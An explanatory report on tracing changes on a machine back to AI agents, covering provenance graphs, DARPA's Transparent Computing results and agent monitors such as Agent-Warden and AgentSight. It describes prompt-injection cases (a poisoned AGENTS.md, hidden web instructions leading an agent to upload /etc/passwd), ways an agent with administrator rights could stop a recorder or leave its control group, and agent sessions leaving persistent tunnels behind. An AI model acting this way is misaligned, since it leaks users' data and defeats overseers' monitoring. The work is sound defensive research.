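A recorder at any of these points captures what goes into a process and what comes out, but not which input a particular output used. This causes little trouble for a short process like the script, which has few inputs. A long-running process can read thousands of files, and the time rule then links each output to everything the process has read so far. Researchers call the resulting growth of false links "dependency explosion" or "dependence explosion".

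The backup job is an example. Suppose it copies 200 files, reading one and uploading it over a new connection before it opens the next. There are 200 real links between files and uploads. In the graph, however, the first upload depends on one file, the second on two, and the last on all 200. The total is

1 + 2 + … + 200 = (200 × 201) / 2 = 20,100.

About 99% of these links (19,900) are false. If the cache file with the token was the 40th file, a forward trace from it reaches uploads 40 to 200, which is 161 uploads, although only one contains the token. A backward trace from the 40th upload returns 40 files, only one of which was sent in that upload. If the job had read all 200 files before sending anything, the time rule would not exclude any links, and the graph would contain 40,000 of them.

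The effect compounds when one long-running program passes data to another. Zeng, Zhang and Liang (2022) illustrate this with an attack in which false links build up at two programs, the downloader `wget` and the web server `nginx`. An analyst who follows every link out of the first program may have to follow every link out of the second too.

Many long-running programs spend most of their time in a loop that handles one request after another. Irshad and colleagues found this pattern in a study of more than 100 open-source applications, including web servers, browsers and email programs. A request usually has little to do with the one before it, so several research teams have tried to divide a process into units, one per request, so that an output depends only on the inputs in its own unit.

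An agent's harness also runs in a loop, but its rounds are less independent because the conversation carries over from one to the next. A file the agent printed in the morning may have influenced a command it ran in the afternoon. Splitting the session into one unit per tool call would remove false links but could also remove true ones.

### Could have flowed, or did flow

All the graphs described so far use coarse tracking, which shows only that data could have moved from one place to another. In the token example, the script read the token file and then wrote the cache file. The same two events would appear if the script had only checked that the token existed and written the word "ready". The sizes of the read and the write can add circumstantial evidence, but not proof, because a 40-byte write after a 40-byte read looks like a copy.

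Byte-level tracking (taint tracking) can show that the data did move. When the script reads the token, the tracking software marks each byte as coming from that file. It then follows the program instruction by instruction. A copy of a marked byte gets the same mark, and the result of combining two bytes gets the marks of both. When the script writes to the cache file, the software checks which of the bytes being written are marked. For the backup job, the same method would identify which one of the 161 uploads contained the token.

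Few organisations would track every instruction on a working system, because doing so slows programs down a great deal. This tracking can also miss a leak. A malicious script could test whether the first character of the token is "a" and, if so, write its own "a", then repeat the test for other possible characters and positions. The output would match the token even though the script never copied a marked byte. Programmers call this an implicit flow because the information passes through the program's decisions.

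A tracker could catch implicit flows by marking everything a decision affects. Irshad and colleagues cite a result in which this simple approach gave false-positive rates of up to 97% on a standard set of test programs. Almost every output then appears to depend on almost every input, the problem byte-level tracking was meant to solve.

Sekar and colleagues defend coarse tracking by arguing that it will not miss any effect of an attack, as long as the log is complete. That is a strong reason to start with it after a leak, because a missing link could leave a stolen token in use, while a false link wastes an investigator's time. Coarse tracking is less suitable for making an accusation, since it would wrongly cast suspicion on 160 of the 161 uploads in the example.

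Some systems let an investigator choose the level of detail after an incident. Inam and colleagues describe recorders that save enough information to replay a virtual machine's activity one instruction at a time. The investigator can then run the slow byte-level analysis on only the few processes that matter, such as the script and the backup job.

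## What did DARPA's Transparent Computing programme show?

Between 2015 and 2019, several research teams tested provenance graphs against professional attackers. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the work under a programme called Transparent Computing. It targeted the advanced persistent threat, an intruder who moves slowly through a network for months or years and whose individual actions look ordinary. *Transparent Computing*, DARPA's summary, describes modern computers as black boxes. The plan was to record how their parts interact, link the records into graphs, and use the graphs to catch intruders early and to work out afterwards what they had done.

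### Teams, data and staged attacks

DARPA had some teams build systems to capture provenance and others build detectors that searched it for attacks. Raytheon BBN, a defence contractor, ran the test network that connected them. Kudu Dynamics, a security company, supplied the red team that carried out the attacks. The teams met in five exercises, called engagements, in September 2016, May 2017, April and November 2018, and May 2019. BBN's final report, *Scalable Transparency Architecture for Research Collaboration (STARC)* (Griffith, Kong and colleagues, 2020), describes how the exercises grew. In the last one, the capture systems produced 12.7 billion records, about 2.7 terabytes.

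DARPA later released data from five of the capture systems:

| System | What it ran on | What it recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRACE | Linux | System calls, plus markers showing where a program began and finished a piece of work |
| CADETS | FreeBSD, another Unix-like system | Kernel trace events, which a separate program matched up across machines |
| THEIA | Linux | System events, plus enough information to replay a program's run |
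| ClearScope | Android phones | Activity on the phone, with tags linking data to its sources |
| FiveDirections | Windows | Process, file and network events, from a recorder that nobody could set to stop publishing |

All of them had to publish in one shared format, the Common Data Model, so that a detector could read records from a phone and a server in the same way. The format represents an event as a node rather than an edge, because one system call can involve several files or processes. It also allowed tags that narrow down which inputs an output depended on. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 100 files and then writes one. A capture system that knew more than the order of the calls could report that the output depended only on the 10th and 97th files.

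Few of the systems had that much information, and most of the programme's work on dependency explosion went into finding ways to get it with tolerable overhead.

### TRACE and execution units

TRACE came from SRI International and several universities. It used the Linux audit subsystem to record system calls, 47 kinds in the first engagement and 66 by the last. To limit false links, it also divided long-running programs into execution units, usually one for each pass through the loop that handles requests.

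Irshad and colleagues used three common features to find these loops. The loops tend to sit at the top level of the program, they make system calls that read or write data, and they take up most of the running time. TRACE's developers then modified the program to write a log entry whenever it entered or left the body of such a loop.

In the token leak, treating each pass through the backup job's loop as a unit would cut the graph's links between files and uploads from 20,100 to the 200 real ones. A forward trace from the cache file would then reach one upload instead of 161.

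Many programs do not divide neatly into units. One thread of a server may queue a request that another thread takes out later, so a single request spans two units. TRACE's developers analysed the program's code beforehand to find data structures that threads share. When one unit wrote to such a structure and another read from it, TRACE linked the two units.

At first, this tracking added a lot of running time and log data. In the first engagement, TRACE reported every relevant read and write of shared memory, and Firefox produced a very large number of them. The team later changed the modified program to keep those reads and writes in its own memory and report only the last confirmed dependency between any two units. On three browser benchmarks, the running time that unit tracking added to Firefox fell from an average of 452% to 18%, and the added log volume fell from 3,984% to 10%.

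Recording a machine can add overhead that the 18% figure leaves out. Griffith and colleagues measured a whole computer running simulated office work, and its processor was busy 27% of the time when TRACE published its records, compared with 5% when publishing was off. They thought a user might not notice the difference. Sekar and colleagues, who call TRACE the most mature provenance collector for Linux, point out that it is slowed by the audit subsystem it relies on. In their tests, that subsystem alone slowed two programs that make system calls almost constantly by factors of about five and eight. The overhead on a developer's machine during a large build probably falls between that of the office computer and that of these stress tests.

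TRACE could also follow an attacker from one machine to the next. The recorders at each end of a connection independently built the same identifier from the connection's start time and the two machines' addresses and port numbers. This works only if the machines' clocks agree, and BBN found clock errors several times before it added a monitor for them in the final engagement.

The main limitation of execution units is that somebody has to analyse and modify each long-running program before the incident. A program that nobody has prepared remains one large node. BBN met this problem when testing whether provenance could be used to decide, in real time, which web requests to block. In the fifth engagement, the web server passed its requests to a separate, long-lived process that ran the site's PHP code. The detection team could see many exchanges between the two processes but could not tell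 which request had led to which database query, because TRACE, CADETS, THEIA and FiveDirections all lacked the tags needed to link them.

### Replay in THEIA

THEIA, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, instead left detailed analysis until someone needed it. A program repeats the same steps if it receives the same inputs in the same order, so a replay recorder saves whatever could differ between runs, such as network data, clock times and the order in which threads ran. An investigator can later rerun the program from this recording with byte-level tracking switched on.

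In the leaked-token case, replaying only the backup job would narrow the 161 candidate uploads to one, and no one would have had to prepare the backup program in advance.

In the third and fifth engagements, BBN gave each detection team its own machine for replaying THEIA's recordings, so this slow work happened away from the machine under observation. Griffith and colleagues found that, on the observed machine, THEIA used less processor time on average than TRACE but had much higher peaks. Speed still matters when choosing a recorder, and Sekar and colleagues left RAIN, another fine-grained system, out of their comparison because such systems are built for precision more than performance.

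### What the red team got past

The method worked on an attack in the first engagement. Firefox visited a malicious website, which took control of the browser. The browser then downloaded and ran a program that connected to the attacker, gathered information about the machine and sent that information out. TRACE could not record the takeover itself, which happened in memory, but it recorded every later stage, as well as Firefox setting aside memory for executable code. One detection team found all five stages and another found four.

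Irshad and colleagues went back through TRACE's data after each engagement to see which steps had left evidence:

| Engagement | Attacks | Steps with evidence in the data | Steps found by at least one detection team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 3 | 15 of 17 | 15 |
| May 2017 | 4 | 15 of 21 | 10 |
| April 2018 | 4 | 17 of 21 | 17 |
| November 2018 | 8 | 30 of 41 | 26 |

In total, 77 of the 100 steps had evidence, and at least one team found 68. Across all five engagements, the researchers put the share with evidence at over 80%. The figures in the right-hand column are higher than a company should expect, because they combine the results of up to three teams and a company would normally have one. In the fifth engagement, when some detection teams had other commitments, the only team working on TRACE's data found one of 14 steps.

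The gaps in TRACE's data had ordinary causes. In May 2017 most of one attack was missing, and the red team concluded that someone had probably put the wrong processes or users on TRACE's list of things to ignore. In November 2018 the attackers injected code into the program that handles remote logins, using a system call that TRACE did not yet record. In another attack that month they gained administrator rights and killed the recorder, so TRACE captured nothing they did afterwards. Before the next engagement, TRACE's developers made it record that system call and added some self-protection.

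This is still encouraging for investigators, because the developers did not choose the attacks and most steps left a record even when nobody noticed them at the time. But finding a step in the data is much easier with the red team's notes, which an investigator doesn't have after a real break-in.

### Detectors with near-perfect scores

The released data became the standard test for provenance-based intrusion detectors, programs that search a graph for signs of an attack. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main designs differ. SLEUTH passes tags along the graph's edges, so a process that reads an untrusted download, for example, becomes untrusted too. HOLMES looks for combinations of suspicious information flows. UNICORN condenses a long-running graph into summaries. KAIROS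 trains a neural network on how the graph changes over time and scores each event by how unusual it is.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) note in *Where the Numbers Come From* that recent detectors, including KAIROS, report near-perfect scores on large provenance graphs. Their audit of nine released detectors shows that some of those scores are a poor guide to the alarms an analyst would receive.

The clearest case is ThreaTrace, which labels individual nodes as suspicious. On the CADETS data from the third engagement, it raised 994 alarms among 357,173 nodes. Its reported precision, the share of detections that are correct, was 0.938, but only seven of the alarms were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list marked as part of the attack. The high score came from a rule that counted an attack node as found if there was an alarm within two steps of it in the graph, and ignored false alarms within the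 same distance of an attack node. This rule credited ThreaTrace with finding 12,847 of the 12,852 nodes on its list.

Researchers also disagree about which nodes belong to the attack. In the same data, ThreaTrace's list has 12,852 nodes, while the developers of another detector, Orthrus, marked 46. Moon and colleagues scored the same output from a third detector, MAGIC, against both lists. Its precision was 0.944 with ThreaTrace's list and below 0.001 with Orthrus's. They do not say which list is right. Much of the difference in precision arises because ThreaTrace's list is so much longer, but an investigator who read only "94% precision" would badly misjudge the tool.

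Some detectors also had an unfair advantage, because the released code of Orthrus, ThreaTrace, MAGIC and a simpler detector called Velox used the attack labels in the test data to choose a version of the trained model or an alarm threshold. Moon and colleagues removed this advantage from four configurations in a shared testing framework and measured how well each found separate attacks without false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33, but the ranking did not change. For KAIROS, they found fixed cutoffs for each day with no explanation of their source. They classed these cutoffs as opaque and did not accuse KAIROS's developers of using the test data.

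### An easy test

Even a fair score can mislead if the data make attacks too easy to spot. During the third engagement, scripts generated the harmless background activity, and the attackers worked only from about nine to five on weekdays so that the detection teams could be on duty. In *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release*, the programme's manager, Keromytis (2018), warned that the data were "practically guaranteed to be imperfect" because research prototypes had produced them.

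Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, tested four kinds of detector, including KAIROS, on the DARPA data and other public data sets. They measured two effects that raised every detector's scores. Scripted background activity is repetitive, so a detector that has seen it in training easily recognises it as harmless. Attack behaviour that never appears in the training data is also easy to spot.

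Guerra and colleagues compared a trivial allowlist with four learned detectors on four data sets from the third engagement. The allowlist flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. No detector could use the final test period for tuning. At the chosen alarm thresholds, the allowlist had the highest F1 score on all four data sets. F1 combines the share of attack processes a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

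The same experiment shows that a detector can raise correct alarms without finding enough of an attack to support an investigation. On the CADETS data, 88% of Velox's alarms were correct on average, but its F1 score was 0.007, meaning it found well under 1% of the attack processes. Such alarms could alert a company to an intruder, but somebody would still have to trace nearly everything the intruder did. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random attack process above a random harmless one. On the THEIA data, MAGIC had an AUROC of 0.976 but flagged no attack processes at its threshold. Attack processes are so rare that even a small share of harmless processes with high scores can outnumber them.

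The data still have some use for comparing detectors. THEIA's records name programs, commands and files much more completely than those in the other three sets, and on THEIA the team's own neural model, Theseus, clearly beat the other learned detectors. Theseus also beat the allowlist once the researchers lowered Theseus's alarm threshold, though they tried the lower thresholds on the test data. The CADETS data contain only 130 different command strings across nearly 225,000 processes, so a sophisticated model has little to learn from them.

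DARPA also ran a larger pilot to find out whether the technology could scale to a thousand client machines, according to its *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)*. The resulting data cover nine days in September 2019, with attacks on the last three, and have no documentation of the harmless activity. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) later found errors in the data and produced corrections and new labels.

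### From scripted attackers to agents

The methods for capturing and tracing events apply to agents almost unchanged. An agent that reads a file and opens a connection makes the same system calls as a human intruder, and the kernel records them the same way. The recorder still needs protection from the programs it watches, because an agent with administrator rights could stop it, as the red team did. It can also be hard to tell which request to a long-lived process caused which effect. An agent's harness has this problem unless each tool call can serve as an execution unit.

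The detectors are harder to reuse. Much of their success came from spotting programs that the machine had never run before, but a coding agent routinely writes and runs new scripts. An allowlist would flag many of these and could still miss an agent that sent out a secret with an everyday tool such as `curl`. Training on scripted office activity also gives a detector no examples of normal agent behaviour.

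Labelling agent activity would also be difficult. In the engagements, the red team was hostile by definition and kept notes, so researchers had a basis for arguing about which processes belonged to an attack. An agent that deletes a directory may have made a mistake, followed an attacker's instruction or done what the user wanted, and the system calls can be the same in each case.

The programme's attacks also had no language model between input and action. When the malicious website took over Firefox, each step from the connection to a process, a file and a new program was an event on the machine. An agent that reads a malicious web page sends the text to a model, often on another company's servers, and receives a command in reply, but the graph shows this exchange only as data going out and coming back.

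Replay does not remove this gap. It would feed the saved reply to the harness again, and byte-level tracking would mark the resulting command as coming from the model provider's connection. An investigator still could not tell whether the command came from the web page, the user's request or something else in the prompt, even though the same technique could pick out one upload among 161.

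## Can a change on a machine be traced back to an agent?

An investigator often starts with a change, such as a new file or an altered setting, and has to find out whether an agent made it. The simplest test is to check whether the process that made the change descends from the agent's harness. A recorder that logs each `fork` and `clone` can list all of the harness's descendants, and if the process is among them, the change traces back to the harness.

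This works for the cache file in the token leak, because the log connects the script to the harness through five generations of processes. A list of currently running processes would be a poor substitute, because Linux gives a process a new parent when its original parent exits, and the list then no longer shows the connection to the agent. Whoever starts the agent can guard against this by running it inside a boundary that its descendants cannot easily leave.

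### Drawing a boundary

One such boundary is the control group, a named set of processes that administrators mostly use to limit memory and processor time. According to *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation, every process belongs to exactly one control group, and a new process starts in its parent's group. If the harness runs in its own group, a background process that outlives its parent still belongs to that group. The kernel can also notify a recorder when the last process in the group has ended.

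A process's group can change, however. A program with the right permissions can move a process by writing its ID to another group's file, but any children the process already has stay where they are. If an administrator gives an ordinary user control of one part of the group tree, that user cannot move processes into or out of that part. An agent with full administrator rights could move itself out.

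A PID namespace, which containers normally use, is stricter. It gives a set of processes their own ID numbers, starting from 1. According to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process can never change its PID namespace once created, and it can start children in a nested namespace but not in an enclosing one. Process 1 normally becomes the parent of any orphaned processes. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, so no background job outlives the container. The separate numbering complicates an investigation, because the same script might be process 31 in the container's log and process 48213 in the host's, and someone has to match the two.

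King and colleagues relied on this boundary for the agent sessions they recorded with `strace`. No process outside a session's container could descend from the traced process, and each session had its own log. In a check with several sessions running at once, no event ended up in the wrong log.

They distinguish attribution from containment. A container can show which session made a system call without being strong enough to stop a compromised tool from reaching the host. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the recorder. They had to give the container a tracing privilege to run `strace` inside it, and a malicious agent could, in principle, use that privilege to interfere with the recording.

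An administrator can also open a shell inside a running container. The shell belongs to the container's namespace, but its parent process is outside. A recorder that attributes events by namespace would count the administrator's commands as the agent's, while one that follows descent from the container's first process would not.

### Agents without a boundary

King and colleagues list three situations that their method does not cover. First, someone on a shared host may start an agent without a container or any other wrapper. Second, an agent may run as a long-lived service that started before the recorder did, so its earlier child processes are missing from the log. If that service handles requests from several people, tracing descent leads only to the service, not to the session responsible for the change. Third, an agent may be built into a code editor or another desktop program.

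The editor is the hardest of these cases, because the developer and the agent may start commands from the same program. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes this problem in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent's commands look the same as the developer's to security software because they run under the developer's account, in processes the developer launched. Elastic used Cursor's hooks to log each tool call and collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in about two months. The logs show which commands the agent requested, but a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks.

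Operating systems could separate the agent's changes from the user's more reliably by giving the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of this. Windows runs the agent in a separate session and attributes all activity there to the agent's identity. File systems normally record a new file's owner, so a file can still be traced to the agent after its process has ended. But the first release supports only non-interactive sessions. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a typical coding agent still runs in the user's session, where Windows can tag the processes it drives.

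### When the work continues elsewhere

A boundary does not help if the agent leaves something behind for another process to act on. Elastic investigated such a case on a developer's Mac in July 2026. Shells started by Claude Code wrote and loaded LaunchAgent files, which macOS uses to start programs automatically. The programs seemed intended to keep a local web dashboard reachable from the internet through a tunnel. The tunnelling program, ngrok, first appeared under a shell and later also under `launchd`, the macOS service that starts such programs. A search limited to Claude Code's descendants would have missed the activity under `launchd`.

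In cases like this, the link is a file, and macOS keeps a simple record that can help. The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine, MACL and provenance* (2025) describes `com.apple.provenance`, an attribute macOS attaches to a file to track the app that created or modified it. The same company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) notes that apps signed by Apple, including everything from the App Store, do not get the ID this attribute relies on. If the app is a code editor, the attribute also doesn't show whether the developer or the agent made the change. And it records only which app wrote a file, but in the token leak the upload came from a program that read the file.

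### Agent-Warden's four rules

Cui and colleagues built Agent-Warden to follow an agent's influence through files to later readers. Every process and every regular file either has a mark or does not. The agent's process has one from the start, and four rules spread it:

| Rule | Event | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivation | A marked process starts a child or loads a new program | The child gets the mark; the process keeps its own |
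| Writing | A marked process writes to a file | The file gets the mark |
| Reading | A process reads a marked file | The process gets the mark |
| Exit | A marked child process ends | Its parent gets the mark |

Renaming a file does not remove its mark, because the mark is attached to the file's inode (the kernel's object for the file) and not to its name. Agent-Warden passes on a mark only after an operation has succeeded, so a process that tries to read a marked file and gets no data stays unmarked.

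Cui and colleagues added the exit rule to keep short-lived helper processes connected to the work they did. A script often runs a small command and collects its output through a pipe, and Agent-Warden does not yet track pipes. Without the exit rule, the mark would disappear when the command exited, even though the script still had the output.

### The update, by hand

Cui and colleagues also write the rules as a formula. List the processes and files in a row, τ, with 1 for each one that has the mark and 0 for each one that does not. Each event that can spread the mark gives a matrix *C* containing a single 1, in the row of the event's source and the column of its destination. The new row of marks is

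τ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ∨ (τ⁽ᵗ⁾ ⊗ *C*⁽ᵗ⁾).

The symbol ⊗ means matrix multiplication with AND in place of multiplying and OR in place of adding, and ∨ combines two rows entry by entry with OR. Because *C* has only one 1, the formula gives the destination the mark if the source has it, and changes nothing else.

Take six items from the token leak: the harness, the script, the cache file, the backup job, the scheduler, and a disk check that the scheduler runs later. To keep the example small, treat the script as a direct child of the harness. At the start, τ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). When the harness starts the script, *C* has its 1 in row 1, column 2. The product is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and combining it with the old row gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The remaining events work the same way:

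| Event | Harness | Script | Cache file | Backup job | Scheduler | Disk check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness starts script | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script writes cache file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduler starts backup job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup job reads cache file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup job ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
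| Scheduler starts disk check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The backup job gets the mark when it reads the cache file, even though it does not descend from the harness. But by the end, the disk check, which has nothing to do with the agent, has the mark too.

The formula cannot turn a 1 back into a 0, so the cache file stays marked after the clean-up program overwrites it, even if none of the script's data remains. The formula also has no column for the upload, because Agent-Warden covers processes and regular files but not network connections. An investigator would need another recorder to find out where the backup job sent the data.

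In practice, Agent-Warden updates only the one or two items involved in each event instead of multiplying matrices. It sends the new edge to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which assembles the graph. The investigator needs this graph as well as the marks because, if two agents run on the machine, both start with a mark of 1, and only the edges show which of them influenced a file.

### Where the marks are kept

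Agent-Warden has two interchangeable ways of storing marks. Warden-Hash, which suits older kernels, keeps them in a table and looks up each process by its ID. Because Linux reuses process IDs, the recorder has to delete a process's entry when the process ends. Otherwise, an unrelated program that later received the same ID could get the agent's mark.

Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's object for the process or file. When the kernel discards the object, it discards the mark too, so a new process cannot pick up an old mark by accident. All the threads of a process share one mark.

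A file can lose its mark when the mark is tied to a kernel object. The kernel can drop a file's inode object from memory, for example when memory runs short, and the file then remains on disk without its mark. A restart has the same effect. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the delayed read came about 77 seconds into the recording. The cache file in the token leak sat for twelve hours before the backup job read it, which gives the kernel far more time to drop the mark. Cui and colleagues suggest saving marks on disk as extended attributes, as macOS does for its provenance record, which adds some overhead.

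### Thirty out of thirty

In the staged comparison with Langfuse, the independent monitoring script used `cat` to read the agent's renamed file, and Langfuse missed the read. The reading rule gave the mark to `cat`, and the exit rule passed it to the monitoring script when `cat` ended.

Cui and colleagues did 30 runs with each way of storing marks on each of two machines, one x86 and one ARM, producing 120 graphs in all. They inspected every graph by hand, and all of them contained the complete chain.

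The test of Agent-Warden's overhead used a different, artificial workload that started processes and read, wrote and renamed files 1,000 times. On the ARM machine, both versions of Agent-Warden added 3.5% to the running time. On the x86 machine, Warden-Hash added 0.2% and Warden-Local 1.1%, but the results varied by more than that from round to round, so the difference between the two versions means little. The overhead is low enough that an organisation could plausibly leave such a recorder running, though the test did not include real agent sessions.

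The 120 successes show that Agent-Warden applies its rules consistently, but not how accurate its attributions are, because Cui and colleagues designed the chain in advance and checked only that the expected links appeared. They did not count false marks, so a recorder that marked every process on the machine would also have passed. A useful next test would run unrelated jobs alongside the agent and count how many are marked as the agent's.

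### Too many suspects

The rules are certain to produce some false marks because they deliberately include weak links. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule marks a parent even if the parent never used its child's output. They also note that when a process has lost its original parent, the mark may go to `systemd`, which starts most services on many Linux machines. Every service that `systemd` started afterwards would then inherit the mark under the derivation rule, leaving an investigator with a list of suspects that covered much of the machine.

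The same team reversed the exit rule in a later design, *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which stops programs from using the network once they have touched a protected file. One of its tests requires that a child's exit not mark the parent, and ContractWarden passed it in all 30 runs. It can do without the exit rule partly because it tracks pipes and local sockets directly. False marks also do more harm here, since each one can cut a harmless program off from the network.

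ContractWarden gives each task its own mark, for up to 64 tasks at a time, which would help on shared machines. But reusing these marks is difficult. The system keeps each task's processes in a control group, so it can detect when they have all ended, but a file may carry the task's mark for much longer. If a new task received the same mark, that file would appear to belong to the new task.

Bao and colleagues limit the spread differently in AgentLoupe, which labels processes, files and sockets and also aims to connect effects to particular exchanges with the model. They tested it on a poisoned `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. One session wrote a malicious instruction into the file, and a later session followed it after an ordinary request from the user. AgentLoupe gave the later session a new label and linked it to the old one, so an investigator could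 see the influence without treating the two sessions as one. This seems better than a single permanent mark, but Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how many links AgentLoupe adds wrongly or misses.

Marking too many processes can be justified. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which marks any process that may have received sensitive data. When a tool reads a secret and returns its output through a pipe, Argus marks the agent and every command it starts afterward. Most of those commands will not contain the secret, but the model could copy it into any of them, and nothing at the kernel level would show which.

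Generous rules do make the absence of a mark more informative. If a recorder marked everything the agent could have influenced, an investigator could rule out every unmarked file. Investigators can't yet do this with Agent-Warden, because it misses data that programs exchange through shared memory, sockets and some faster methods of reading and writing files. It can therefore leave files unmarked that the agent influenced, as well as mark files that the agent did not influence.

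### Influence and responsibility

The mark on the backup job, even if correct, means only that the job read a file written by a descendant of the agent's process. It does not mean that the agent intended the upload or knew that the backup existed. The backup would have run that night anyway, and the colleague decided to send the cache directory to a server that outsiders could read.

Process descent has the same limit. The package's script was a descendant of the harness, but the agent did not write it and may never have read it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a related problem in file access control. When an agent starts a compiler, the compiler inherits the agent's label, so a rule that blocks the agent from a file also blocks the build. The label does not distinguish the agent's own actions from those of a tool it runs. In a report on the token leak, it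 would be accurate to write that a process started during the agent's session wrote the cache file. The graph does not support the stronger claim that the agent copied the token.

In the case on the developer's Mac, Elastic could not tell from the machine's records whether the activity was malicious. Shells running under Claude Code had sent login details to an address on a free tunnelling service, opened another tunnel and set programs to keep running after the session ended. An intruder or a developer who wanted to reach a dashboard remotely might do all of this. Elastic advises analysts to record both explanations when the evidence supports both. Approval records would have been of limited help because some sessions ran with a setting that skips permission prompts.

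## Can an effect be tied to one particular tool call?

One session can contain hundreds of tool calls, so an investigator who has found the right session may still have many calls to check. In the token leak, the log stores the developer's prompt, the approval and the command under one call. These records help explain the theft only if the investigator can show that that call caused the script to run.

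King and colleagues found that identifying which session caused an effect is fairly easy when each session has its own container, but nothing comparable separates the tool calls within a container. The mark that Cui and colleagues spread from an agent's process can't distinguish the calls either, because it is the same for every call the agent makes.

Tying an effect to a tool call is still simple when there is only one candidate call. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent's log contains one call to a script named `sync_cache.sh`, with exit status zero, while system-level logs record the malicious script's activity.

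### Why tool calls are hard to separate

Agents often repeat the same tool call. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs of coding tasks and found three or more shell calls in a row with the same test command in 28 of 33 runs with one model and 108 of 111 with another. The longest series had 56 calls. If an agent called `make test` 56 times, the command's text would not show which call leaked the token. The time of the leak would, provided that each call ended before the next began and left nothing behind that could leak the token later.

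That condition fails when an agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents, which can work at the same time. Two sub-agents may start the same program within a fraction of a second of each other, and both processes descend from the same harness.

Sub-agents may share a process. Wong and Chen tested ExecWeave, their tool for combining agent and system records, on a group of agents built with the AutoGen framework. All three links from agents to processes led to the same process. Kernel events from that process carry the same process ID whichever agent was responsible.

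A tool call also doesn't always correspond to one new process. A build server might start during one call and keep running to serve later ones, so the later calls produce no new process for an investigator to find. An editing tool may not start a process if the harness writes the file itself. An ordinary shell command puts a shell between the harness and the program named in the log.

### How AgentSight joins the records

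Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to close the semantic gap from outside the agent. It records the agent's conversation with the model and its requests to the kernel, neither of which the agent can easily avoid.

The conversation normally travels over an encrypted connection, so someone recording network traffic cannot read it. But the harness passes readable text to an encryption library before sending it, and gets readable text back after the library decrypts a reply. AgentSight attaches small eBPF programs to the library functions that do this, usually `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, and copies the text. It also reassembles replies, which often arrive in pieces.

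Other eBPF programs record process starts, file openings and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants, which greatly reduces the volume. AgentSight then uses three signals to match the model's replies with these events:

| Signal | What AgentSight checks | Result for `make test` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process lineage | Whether the process descends from the agent | The shell, `make` and the script all do |
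| Timing | Whether the event came soon after a reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds | The shell may pass; the token read, six seconds after the shell started, does not |
| Arguments | Whether a filename, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call | `make test` matches; the path of the token file does not |

The match is therefore strongest where the shell starts and weaker further down the process tree. Only process ancestry connects the reply to the script's reading of the token. Timing could also fail at the first step, because a person in the invented case approved the command before it ran, and few people can read and approve a command in half a second.

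After matching, AgentSight sends the combined record to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a written explanation and a confidence score. The model can flag reading a password file as unrelated to building a program, which a rule based on filenames might miss. But it can't correct a wrong match, and the record it reads may contain text from an attacker.

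### What AgentSight found, and its cost

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and captured the whole sequence from the web page to the upload. The second model gave the sequence a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

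In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments. AgentSight detected unusual resource use, and the analysing model identified the repeated error. In the third case, six coding agents worked on one project. The merged record of 3,153 events showed that some agents were waiting for others to release locked files.

These cases show that the combined record can explain behaviour that neither source could alone. They provide little evidence about whether AgentSight can pick the right tool call out of several similar ones, because the attack had one suspicious sequence and the researchers knew what it was. The researchers write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they did not check individual links against a list of correct answers.

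AgentSight added an average of 2.9% to the time Claude Code took on three tasks, with 3.4% for studying a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for a compilation. Each figure comes from only three runs with AgentSight and three without. Bao and colleagues later measured AgentSight's overhead on similar tasks, with five runs each, and found 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%.

By August 2026 AgentSight had reached version 1.0.29, which can save sessions to a database and export model calls in OpenTelemetry's format. Some agents, including Claude Code, contain their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside each program. Zheng and colleagues say AgentSight can't trace Cursor through eBPF. It reads Cursor's own session files instead, so the investigator again depends on a record that the agent's software wrote.

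### Labels for each request

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe partly to avoid matching events after the fact, as AgentSight does. When the harness sends a new, independent prompt to the model, AgentLoupe gives the sending thread a numbered label, which spreads to child processes, files and network connections. AgentLoupe records each event with its label, so it doesn't rely on a time window that could expire.

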